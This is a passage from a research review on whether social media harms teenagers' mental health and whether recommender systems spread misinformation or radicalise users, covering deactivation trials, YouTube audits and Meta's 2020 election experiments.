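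Other researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in the same way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health after broadband arrived, mostly among young people and especially girls and women. They found one study, from the United States in 2000–2008, that showed an improvement, which it attributed mainly to better local economies. Broadband brings much more than social media, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of social media on its own.

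### Paying people to stop

Deactivation studies randomly assign who stops using social media, so their results aren't skewed by who chooses to use it. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that social media causes harm to mental health.

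Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed very different studies, including some that never reduced social media use. A re-analysis of his data found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (an effect size of 0.175), possibly because of withdrawal, while longer breaks made them feel better (0.156). A later meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants found improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing. In a small trial of 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, depression and anxiety fell among those limited to an hour of social media a day for three weeks, compared with the rest.

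The largest trial suggests a smaller effect. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues, working with Meta, recruited about 35,000 adult users of Facebook and Instagram. They paid a random group to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The comparison group's week away may have shrunk the difference a little, and an election season is not a typical time. But these effects are a third or less of those from the 32 trials, which averaged only 173 people each. Small trials that find no effect often go unpublished, which would inflate the pooled result.

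All of these trials share the expectation problem that Meta blamed for the failure of its own pilot, Project Mercury. Braghieri and colleagues add that payments and frequent questions about mood could also affect the answers.

The experiments' participants are a bigger problem for the argument about teenagers. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a 2026 review by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found no experiment that had reduced social media use among healthy adolescents. Haidt and Rausch think the effect would be larger on younger teenagers than on students, because the brain is sensitive during puberty. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

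Those who think the trials understate the harm also point out that someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. In a 2023 study, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a world in which most other students quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid for everyone to quit. Such system-level effects appear only when the product changes for everybody. The study of Facebook's rollout to colleges captures them, because whole campuses got access at once, but its estimate of 0.085 is no larger than those from the pooled trials. The comparison is rough, though, because Facebook in 2005 was much less absorbing than TikTok.

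### What a small average can hide

Whether an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations is worth worrying about depends on how the effect is spread among teenagers. Suppose 100,000 teenagers take a hypothetical depression test whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Without social media, 10,000 of them would score above the threshold for depression, and 1,000 above a higher threshold for severe depression. If social media raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations, or half a point, it could do so by raising every teenager's score by half a point, or by raising the scores of 5,000 teenagers by ten points each and leaving the other 95,000 unchanged.

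| Case | Rise in average | Depressed | Severely depressed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Everyone rises by half a point | 0.5 | 11,900 | 1,300 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 teenagers rise by ten points | 0.5 | 13,300 | 2,800 | 5.5 |

(The figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the 5,000 are a random sample.)

A study that compares averages would report 0.1 whether everyone's score rises by half a point or 5,000 teenagers' scores rise by ten points. In the first case, 1,900 more teenagers cross the line, but they were already close to it and hardly any of them would notice the difference. In the second, severe depression nearly triples and thousands of teenagers become much worse off. The remedies would differ too. A concentrated harm calls for finding the vulnerable teenagers and whatever is hurting them, and a limit on everyone's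 screen time would mostly inconvenience the other 95%.

To tell the cases apart, researchers would need either to compare the whole distribution of scores between the two arms of a trial, especially at the top end, or to take the same people off the platform and put them back several times to see who reliably gets worse. Either approach needs far more data than the field has. Even detecting an average effect of 0.1 takes roughly 1,600 people per arm, by the usual statistical conventions. Those 32 trials averaged about 87 per arm, of whom perhaps four would belong to the badly affected 5%.

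The existing evidence slightly favours the view that the harm is concentrated among some users. Facebook's arrival hurt the students at highest risk most, and an exploratory analysis in the 2020 trial suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect. Twenge's PISA data also show a wider spread among the heaviest users than among light users, with more girls at both the bottom and the top of the scale. But the spread among non-users is just as wide, so it may have more to do with which pupils become non-users or heavy users, or with pupils who choose extreme answers to every question.

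Haidt and Rausch estimate how the improvement of 0.22 standard deviations in wellbeing would affect depression across a population. They use a questionnaire with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. Raising every score by 0.22 standard deviations cuts the share below 41 by a third, from about 7.6% to 5%. Their arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone benefits equally, that a gain measured after a few weeks is real and lasting, and that results from young adults apply to teenagers. If the 2020 trial's figure for Instagram is closer to the truth, the share falls by about 8%. Even that could matter. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute argues that an effect many scholars would call trivial could still add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

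### Time, features and ranking

Almost none of this evidence concerns engagement-based ranking. The correlational studies measure hours of use, and the trials reduce them. The college study measures the effect of access to Facebook as a whole, and the rollout it covers happened almost entirely before Facebook introduced the News Feed in September 2006. The best causal evidence of harm therefore comes from a version of Facebook without a ranked feed. If the harm came from students comparing their social lives with other people's, profiles and photographs were enough to cause it.

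People who give up Instagram lose the ranked feed, the like counts, and messages from both strangers and friends all at once, so a trial that finds them better off can't show which of these did the harm. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, examined the research behind three official American reports and found that 75–90% of the cited work did not even specify a platform.

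Studies of compulsive use come somewhat closer to testing the effects of design, because features such as autoplay and endless scrolling may make an app hard to put down, but they do not vary any of these features. Their questionnaires also tend to include questions about distress and loss of control, which overlap with symptoms of depression, so this overlap may account for part of the link between compulsive use and depression. DSIT's reviewers found that content can have good or bad effects depending on what a teenager sees, which is relevant to recommenders because ranking determines what teenagers see.

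The obvious experiment would keep teenagers on the same app for the same time, change only the order of the posts they see, and ask about their mood. DSIT's reviewers suggest exploring rules that would make companies collect such data during the tests they already run, and share it. The existing evidence on harm mostly supports changes to access, and gives regulators little idea whether changing the ranking objective would help a depressed fifteen-year-old. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to fix the field's recurring faults before many new studies on AI and children repeat them.

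### Where official reviews stand

Official reviews agree that social media use is correlated with poorer adolescent mental health, but none of the main ones treats a population-wide effect as proven. They differ over how to respond to that uncertainty. In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that there was too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe, and urged immediate action. These conclusions can both be true because the Academies looked for proof of harm, while the Surgeon General looked for proof of safety.

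Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared these two reports with the American Psychological Association's advice. The three cited similar kinds of study but seldom the same ones, with only four publications appearing in all three. Of the 355 academic works cited, 59 (17%) used methods that could plausibly support a claim about causes. Some citations did not support the claims they were attached to. For example, the association backed a warning about endless scrolling with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that reached no conclusions about social media. Przybylski is a long-standing sceptic, but readers can check the citations themselves.

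Britain's review, published in January 2026 by a group of 14 scholars led by Orben, found a "small but consistent correlation" but did not establish its cause. The group rated only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined as high quality. The government then commissioned a month-long pilot with 309 families that tested a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and removing chosen apps. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) relied on interviews with teenagers and parents before and after the pilot, so it can describe how families coped but cannot measure an effect on depression.

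Medical researchers have become more willing to act without proof of causation. In October 2026 the *Lancet* published three papers that included an analysis of earlier reviews covering nine million people under 25 (Newton, *Global action needed to protect young people from digital media perils*, 2026). Excessive screen use was associated with poorer mental health, self-harm and sleep problems, and the link between social media and depression was much stronger for girls (Hindustan Times, *Largest review yet ties addictive screen habits to poorer mental health*, 2026). The researchers blamed commercial platform design and said that willpower alone would not protect children (Almeida, *Beyond screen time*, 2026). The UK's Faculty of Public Health supports a minimum age of 16 and says it applies the precautionary principle where the evidence is limited. A month after the *Lancet* papers, *Does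 time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) still described the link with time spent on social media as weak.

Without waiting for better evidence, Australia has already raised its minimum age for social media to 16, and an American jury has found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health. That evidence may come from a trial of reduced social media use in Bradford, in northern England, which Orben is helping to lead with funding from the Wellcome Trust, according to her declaration of interests to the Science Media Centre (2026).

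## Do recommenders spread misinformation and radicalise users, or is this a moral panic?

Research on teenagers mostly measures how long they spend on an app, so it hardly tests the effects of ranking. Critics also say that engagement-based ranking spreads false news to a mass audience and leads some users step by step towards extreme views. Both claims are plausible, since false and extreme posts tend to provoke people, and Facebook's own tests on civic and health posts lend some support to the first.

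Sceptics reply that few people see much of this material, that those who do usually went looking for it, and that the alarm resembles earlier scares about new media.

### How many people see false news

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of exposure, most of which use American data. Researchers usually count how often a panel of volunteers visits, or sees links to, websites that fact-checkers or rating firms consider untrustworthy. Around the 2016 presidential election, 490 such sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers counted television as well, fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet.

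A small minority of people see most of the misinformation. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites around the 2016 US election. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

These counts include true stories from untrustworthy sites and miss false stories on sites that nobody has listed. The panels also capture little of what people see inside phone apps. The best evidence on ranking goes against the critics. In a large randomised test on Facebook and Instagram, the algorithmic feed carried less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did.

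### True stories that mislead

Lists of untrustworthy sites leave out accurate but misleading stories. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied such stories from the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They defined a post's impact as its exposure combined with its power to persuade. CIDRAP summarises the paper in *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

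*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) estimates how links on Facebook affected vaccination intentions among about 233 million American users. In laboratory experiments with 18,725 participants, the researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 Facebook links, then combined the predictions with the number of views each link had received.

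Seeing a false claim about the vaccine lowered people's intentions to get it by 1.5 percentage points. But posts that fact-checkers had flagged received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%, so they lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per user. Unflagged posts that made vaccines look dangerous lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. Many came from mainstream outlets. More than 50 million users saw one Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine.

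The larger number warrants some caution because it extrapolates from what people said they would do just after reading a headline to millions who may have scrolled past it. It also seems to assume that a tenth sceptical headline persuades about as well as the first and that the effect lasts, but Budak and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly. Even if the true figure is a quarter as large, it weakens the argument from rarity, because misleading stories can be widespread even when flagged lies are rare.

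The study is weaker evidence that the recommender is to blame. The Tribune story was true, and users could have seen it in a chronological feed if a friend had shared it. The researchers counted how many people saw each link but did not estimate how many fewer would have seen it under a different ranking.

### The search for the YouTube rabbit hole

The accusation that recommenders radicalise users has mostly been about YouTube. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, describe how it spread in 2018 through press reports and personal stories. YouTube had said that its recommendations produced 70% of watch time, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that the site might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In January 2019 YouTube announced that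 it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later reported that watch time from recommendations of these "borderline" videos had halved.

The first large audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), appeared that August. It used 330,925 videos from 349 channels, and more than 72 million comments, to compare mainstream media channels with three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who argue about subjects such as race and sex differences. The "alt-lite" flirts with white nationalist ideas but denies holding them, and the "alt-right" openly embraces them.

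The researchers had no viewing histories, so they followed people through their comments. Of the people who in 2017 had commented only in the two milder communities and could still be tracked, about 12% went on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Comments seem a fair sign of approval here, since only 5 of the 900 the researchers checked by hand criticised the video.

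The researchers then simulated a viewer who follows recommendations at random for five steps. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following recommended channels, but only about once in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The simulation used recommendations from mid-2019 and did not account for personal history. So the study shows that people moved towards the alt-right, but it does not establish that the recommender was the cause. A viewer could also have found the next channel through a guest appearance, a forum or a friend.

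Ledwich and Zaitsev soon reported the opposite tendency. Their audit of about 800 political channels, described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), found that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. But they too looked at what YouTube shows to a viewer with no watch history.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. The far-right audience was small and shrank slightly after 2016, although its share of total watch time grew from 0.17% to 0.30%. Viewers did not move towards more extreme videos within a single sitting. Those who watched far-right videos also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they already had these tastes when they came to YouTube. The desktop records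 showed what people watched but not what YouTube had offered them. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) objects that such data cannot separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices.

Chen and colleagues persuaded 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. They counted a "rabbit hole" only when a viewer followed a recommendation to a fringe channel that was more extreme than the one they were watching, and did not already subscribe to it or to any other channel of its type. This happened to 3% of participants, and to 1% if only extremist channels, not "alternative" ones, are counted.

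David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research and one of Budak's co-authors, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people who come for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites. The data support this, but a rate of 1% among American adults would be more than two million people in a few months. Watching one video does not make someone an extremist, and 1% of this sample is only about a dozen people, so the figure is weak evidence for either side.

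The study probably misses some cases. The extension did not work on phones, and the definition excludes people who already subscribed to fringe channels, although subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of such channels. Some of these subscribers may have found their first extremist channel through a recommendation before 2019. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures a lower bound.

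Researchers can also train automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what YouTube recommends to them. An audit with 100,000 sock puppets, also described in the 2024 survey, found that recommendations increasingly matched the account's politics, especially on the right. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, by Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, studied the recommendations that real users received and found few paths to extremes. But it also found that the longer people of any ideology followed YouTube's suggestions, the more it pushed them towards moderately conservative videos and a narrower range of content.

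Neither method shows what the same person would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison. They chose 125 real viewing histories, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are otherwise too rare to study. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always clicking the top suggestion in the sidebar. In symbols:

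preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommender served

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have served. The result was positive under all three rules, and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. After a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped suggesting far-right ones within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer.

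This is the strongest evidence that YouTube's recommendations moderate what partisans watch. But it covers only the years after the 2019 change, and it takes each person's taste as given. If earlier recommendations helped form that taste, the formula would still count it as the person's own preference.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change minds. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and found little effect. Participants watched videos on a purpose-built site resembling YouTube for 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is a short time for anyone to become radicalised. In an earlier version of the research, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects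 on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that experiments of this size can miss small effects.

The newest study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026), looked at the YouTube viewing of people whose views had become more extreme. Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how willing they were to support groups that break the law or use violence for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. By the second survey 158 had become markedly more willing, and 52 of these had watched enough YouTube to analyse. The language in the videos these 52 watched scored 6.8% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance than in those watched by 286 people whose views had barely changed. The channels the 52 favoured scored 39.8%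 higher for anger than other channels.

However, 70% of those favoured channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34% of the others, so much of the difference may be between news and entertainment. The anger in what the 52 watched also fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, which counts against the idea that rising exposure changed them. The researchers also had no record of recommendations.

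Nearly all of this evidence concerns YouTube in the United States. TikTok relies on its recommender at least as heavily, but findings about it go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2025 study that revisited earlier TikTok audits, with "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" in its title.

### A ranking that rewards engagement

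None of these studies changed a ranking and let the consequences build up as one user's clicks altered what the next user saw. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small ranking system to do this. Each list held ten articles about the same news event, from outlets across the political spectrum. A participant clicked on one, read it, and could "highlight" it by choosing to like or share it. The article then earned points, and articles with more points rose in the list for the next participant:

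points per click = 1, or 1 + η if the reader also highlighted the article

Here η (eta) is the reward for active engagement and λ (lambda) controls personalization. The system kept separate lists for readers on the left, in the centre and on the right. In each group's list, a click from outside the group counted for only 1 − λ of its full value. Everyone sees the same list when λ is 0, and each group's members alone determine its list when λ is 1.

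In a first experiment, 432 participants were somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top, and they preferred articles from their own side. Participants with the strongest views highlighted about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. The table applies similar rates to two invented articles, with η set to 100.

| Article | Clicks | Highlights | Points when η = 0 | Points when η = 100 |
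|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | 30 | 10 | 30 | 1,030 |
| Strongly partisan | 22 | 11 | 22 | 1,122 |

The centrist article has more readers, but the partisan one ranks higher once highlights count, because one extra highlight outweighs eight extra clicks. Its higher position then brings it more clicks, including some from moderates.

In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, with either no personalization and no reward (λ = 0, η = 0) or the maximum of both (λ = 1, η = 100). With both at their maximum, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on the most partisan articles from their own side, and clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. The gap between what the two sides read widened on every topic except gender policies.

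This is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for radicalisation in the usual sense. The researchers measured clicks, not beliefs, and their most "extreme" category grouped ordinary left- or right-wing outlets with far-left or far-right ones. They changed both settings at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although the simulations suggest that personalization had the stronger effect. With only three lists per topic under each setting, chance could also explain some of the differences between topics.

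The result is compatible with the finding that YouTube moderates its partisan viewers, because the two studies used different baselines. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared an engagement-based ranking with one based on plain clicks, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with what partisans chose for themselves. An engagement-based ranking can be more partisan than a neutral one and still less partisan than what partisan users choose. By then, YouTube had also spent years limiting the spread of borderline videos, which the experimental system did not do.

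### The case for a moral panic

A moral panic is public alarm about something new that is out of proportion to the evidence of harm. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by Amy Orben, who led Britain's recent review of children and social media, describes how such alarms recur. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. On Orben's account, each new medium frightens parents and the press, and politicians hand the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have little theory to carry over from the last medium. By the time they have useful evidence, public concern has moved on to a newer technology.

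Budak and colleagues add that the public hears misleading numbers. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press repeated the figure widely. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the News Feed, or one item in 25,000. Both numbers can be right, because reach counts someone who saw one post the same as someone who saw hundreds. Data limited to widely shared links also overstate how often people click on fake news. Among links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

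Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi offer an explanation in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023). They found that believing others are easier to fool than oneself was the best predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are fairly good at rejecting messages that clash with what they already think, so falsehoods mostly appeal to those already inclined to agree.

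On this view, demand for misinformation and extreme content exists before recommenders supply it. Budak and colleagues point out that opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines, and that the French were holding street protests long before Facebook helped the "yellow vests" to organise theirs. When the far-right site Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' consumption of fringe content moved to similar sites. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* concludes that Americans should put their faith in free expression.

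Some of this reasoning is weaker than it seems. A harm can be large even if people overestimate it. The belief that others are gullible explains why people worry, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to worry. Orben's cycle doesn't distinguish false alarms from real ones, because in both cases the public becomes alarmed before scientists have good data.

### Replies to the sceptics

Many researchers reject the idea of a moral panic. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate and mentions another *Nature* commentary that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The extremism researcher Berger (2024) complained that Budak and colleagues had refuted only "three very specific claims".

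They still want platforms held accountable for the small groups who see the most false and extreme material, because the risk of violence is greatest there. Facebook's own researchers also found the problem concentrated in small groups, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'*. They divided users into 638 segments and found that 10 contained half of all vaccine-hesitant content. In the most hesitant segment, 111 users contributed half of the segment's vaccine-hesitant content. Low average exposure is reassuring when the harm depends on persuading millions, as in an election, but much less so when a few hundred determined people can cause it.

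Low exposure in the United States may also be a poor guide to other countries. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, and 13% of that time went to countries outside the United States. As of 2021 it was available in 110 languages, with people reviewing posts in 70 and its rules published in 50. Budak and colleagues therefore expect people in poorer countries to see more false content. The most serious charge, that Facebook helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, comes from Myanmar.

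Samoa's 2019 measles outbreak shows how hard it is to measure the effect of misinformation on social media. Two children died there in July 2018 after nurses mixed their measles vaccine with the wrong liquid, and anti-vaccine activists used Facebook to discourage vaccination. Coverage fell to 31%, and the outbreak killed 83 people in a country of 200,000. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* presents this as a case of misinformation spreading on social media. But the children's deaths also gave parents a real reason to be afraid, and nobody can tell from these facts how many would have vaccinated their children without Facebook.

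Critics also distrust the reassuring evidence because companies supply much of it. The 0.004% figure for Russian posts came from Facebook's own counts. YouTube claimed that borderline viewing had halved, but Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had independently evaluated this. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms are cutting off data to researchers, particularly in the Global South. The academic evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Nyhan, Rothschild and Watts, three of the five people who wrote the *Nature* review, also co-wrote YouTube studies it relies on. This overlap is a reason to want replication, but it isn't evidence of bias, since Watts also co-wrote the vaccine paper that found unflagged stories had so much influence.

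### Caution or failure?

If the harm was small, a company that waited for evidence before rebuilding its product was being cautious, and Facebook's delays did the public little damage. If the harm was large but concentrated in a small group or outside the United States, those delays were failures, and averages from American panels would have hidden the harm.

YouTube fits neither description well. It changed its recommendations ten months after Tufekci's article and seven months before the first large audit. The change followed public criticism, without a court order, and altered what the recommender promoted, at least for borderline videos. If YouTube had been leading many viewers to extremists, it corrected the problem fairly promptly once the alarm became public, which supports the early-correction claim. If it had not, the change fixed very little. Studies that begin after 2019 can't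 distinguish these possibilities, because rabbit holes would be rare by 2020 in either case.

Better evidence could separate a real harm from a panic:

- **What YouTube recommended before 2019** to people who had never watched a fringe channel. If unsolicited recommendations of extremist videos were as rare in 2018 as in 2020, the alarm was exaggerated. If they were many times more common, the critics were right and the change worked.
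- **How subscribers to extremist channels found their first one.** Mostly external links and searches would favour the sceptics. Mostly recommendations would mean that the 2020 study began after the damage.
- **Vaccination records in places where misleading stories spread widely and places where they did not.** A matching gap in uptake would confirm that the intentions measured in the laboratory affected behaviour.
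- **The same exposure studies in countries with weak news media and little moderation**, including what people see on phones. Low and concentrated exposure there too would greatly strengthen the panic reading.
- **A trial lasting months among heavy viewers of partisan videos**, in which some get recommendations without any reward for engagement. It should measure their support for violence as well as their clicks.

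YouTube could answer the first two from its own records, if it has kept them.

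## What could Meta's 2020 election experiments show?

Audits and browsing records can show what YouTube recommends, but not what the same viewers would have believed under a different ranking. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta gave outside academics a rare chance to test how changing people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram affected their views. Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers, and the researchers surveyed them about politics before and after the vote. The changes greatly altered what people saw but had little effect on their political attitudes.

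Many headline writers took this to mean that Facebook was not to blame for America's divisions. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends partly on who ran them, but mostly on what effects a test on a small share of users can detect.

### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and picked 15 colleagues, who designed the studies with Meta's researchers. Meta paid for the recruiting, surveys and data collection, but the academics took no money from the company. As Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result. The teams also registered their analysis plans before they had the data, so nobody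 could later switch to a more flattering measure unnoticed.

Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not load individual users' records onto their own computers.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project for three years as its independent observer. He sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that the studies were trustworthy but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", was a poor model for others.

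Meta would not let the academics invent new kinds of feed, so they tested changes that needed little new engineering. One team asked for data on who follows whom and did not get it. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have supplied the data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had concealed this or there had been a misunderstanding. Columbia Journalism Review reports that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta provided virtually everything the researchers requested.

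Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its staff recommended finishing the feed experiments first, after telling Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The feed experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent. The first papers came out in July 2023, two years later than planned, and mostly reported that attitudes had not changed.

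Clegg (2023) announced in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers, thought this went beyond the papers' findings. Wagner knew of nobody serious who blamed social media alone for polarization.

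### What the experiments changed

Facebook invited 14.6 million American adults to take part, and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed. Participants with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user.

The main political outcome measured was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The table lists the four main changes to the feed.

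| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | What people saw | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Facebook and Instagram) | Random groups of the volunteers | 3 months | On Facebook, over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources; almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Random groups of the volunteers | 3 months | Less political news; share of posts from friends down 10 percentage points | No significant change in polarization |
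| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | 23,377 | 3 months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No measurable change on eight measures |
| No political advertisements (Facebook and Instagram) | 36,906 on Facebook; 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | On Facebook, none instead of 23 a week on average | No detectable change |

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the first two experiments. People with the chronological feed used Facebook and Instagram less and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. They were partly swapping one recommender for another, which makes a change in their politics less likely. In their Facebook feeds, the share of like-minded content also fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

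Removing reshared posts reduced untrustworthy content, but it also reduced reliable news and left participants knowing less about current events. Reformers who want to slow the spread of falsehoods by cutting reshares therefore face a tradeoff.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced how many posts people saw from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software classed as sharing a user's politics. On a typical day, people in the comparison group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treated group saw 255, of which 92 were from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources on neither side, and people in the treated group were more likely than before to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

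In the like-minded experiment, the estimates for seven of the eight attitude measures were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The experiment could have detected an effect on affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The experiment was therefore precise enough to find a fairly small effect on individuals, about the size of one year's growth.

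One likely reason the experiment found no effect is that politics is a small part of Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. If the same was true of the like-minded posts in the experiment, the treatment cut political posts from like-minded sources from about ten a day to about six. Few people would change their view of the other party because they saw four fewer political posts a day.

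Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects of political advertisements on polarization larger than 0.043 standard deviations, about two years' growth in polarization. A similar explanation applies here, since the advertisements went mostly to each party's own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ones asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. The researchers had planned to continue the experiment into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political advertisements once the polls closed.

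The same project included a 2020 trial that paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram. Those who stayed off for the full six weeks participated less in politics, with most of the drop online, but were no less polarized. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* also reports that leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, though the effect did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. The best estimate was 2.6%, enough to decide a close election. Even an experiment on nearly 20,000 people can thus be too small to settle whether an effect of that size is real.

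### The emergency ranking measures

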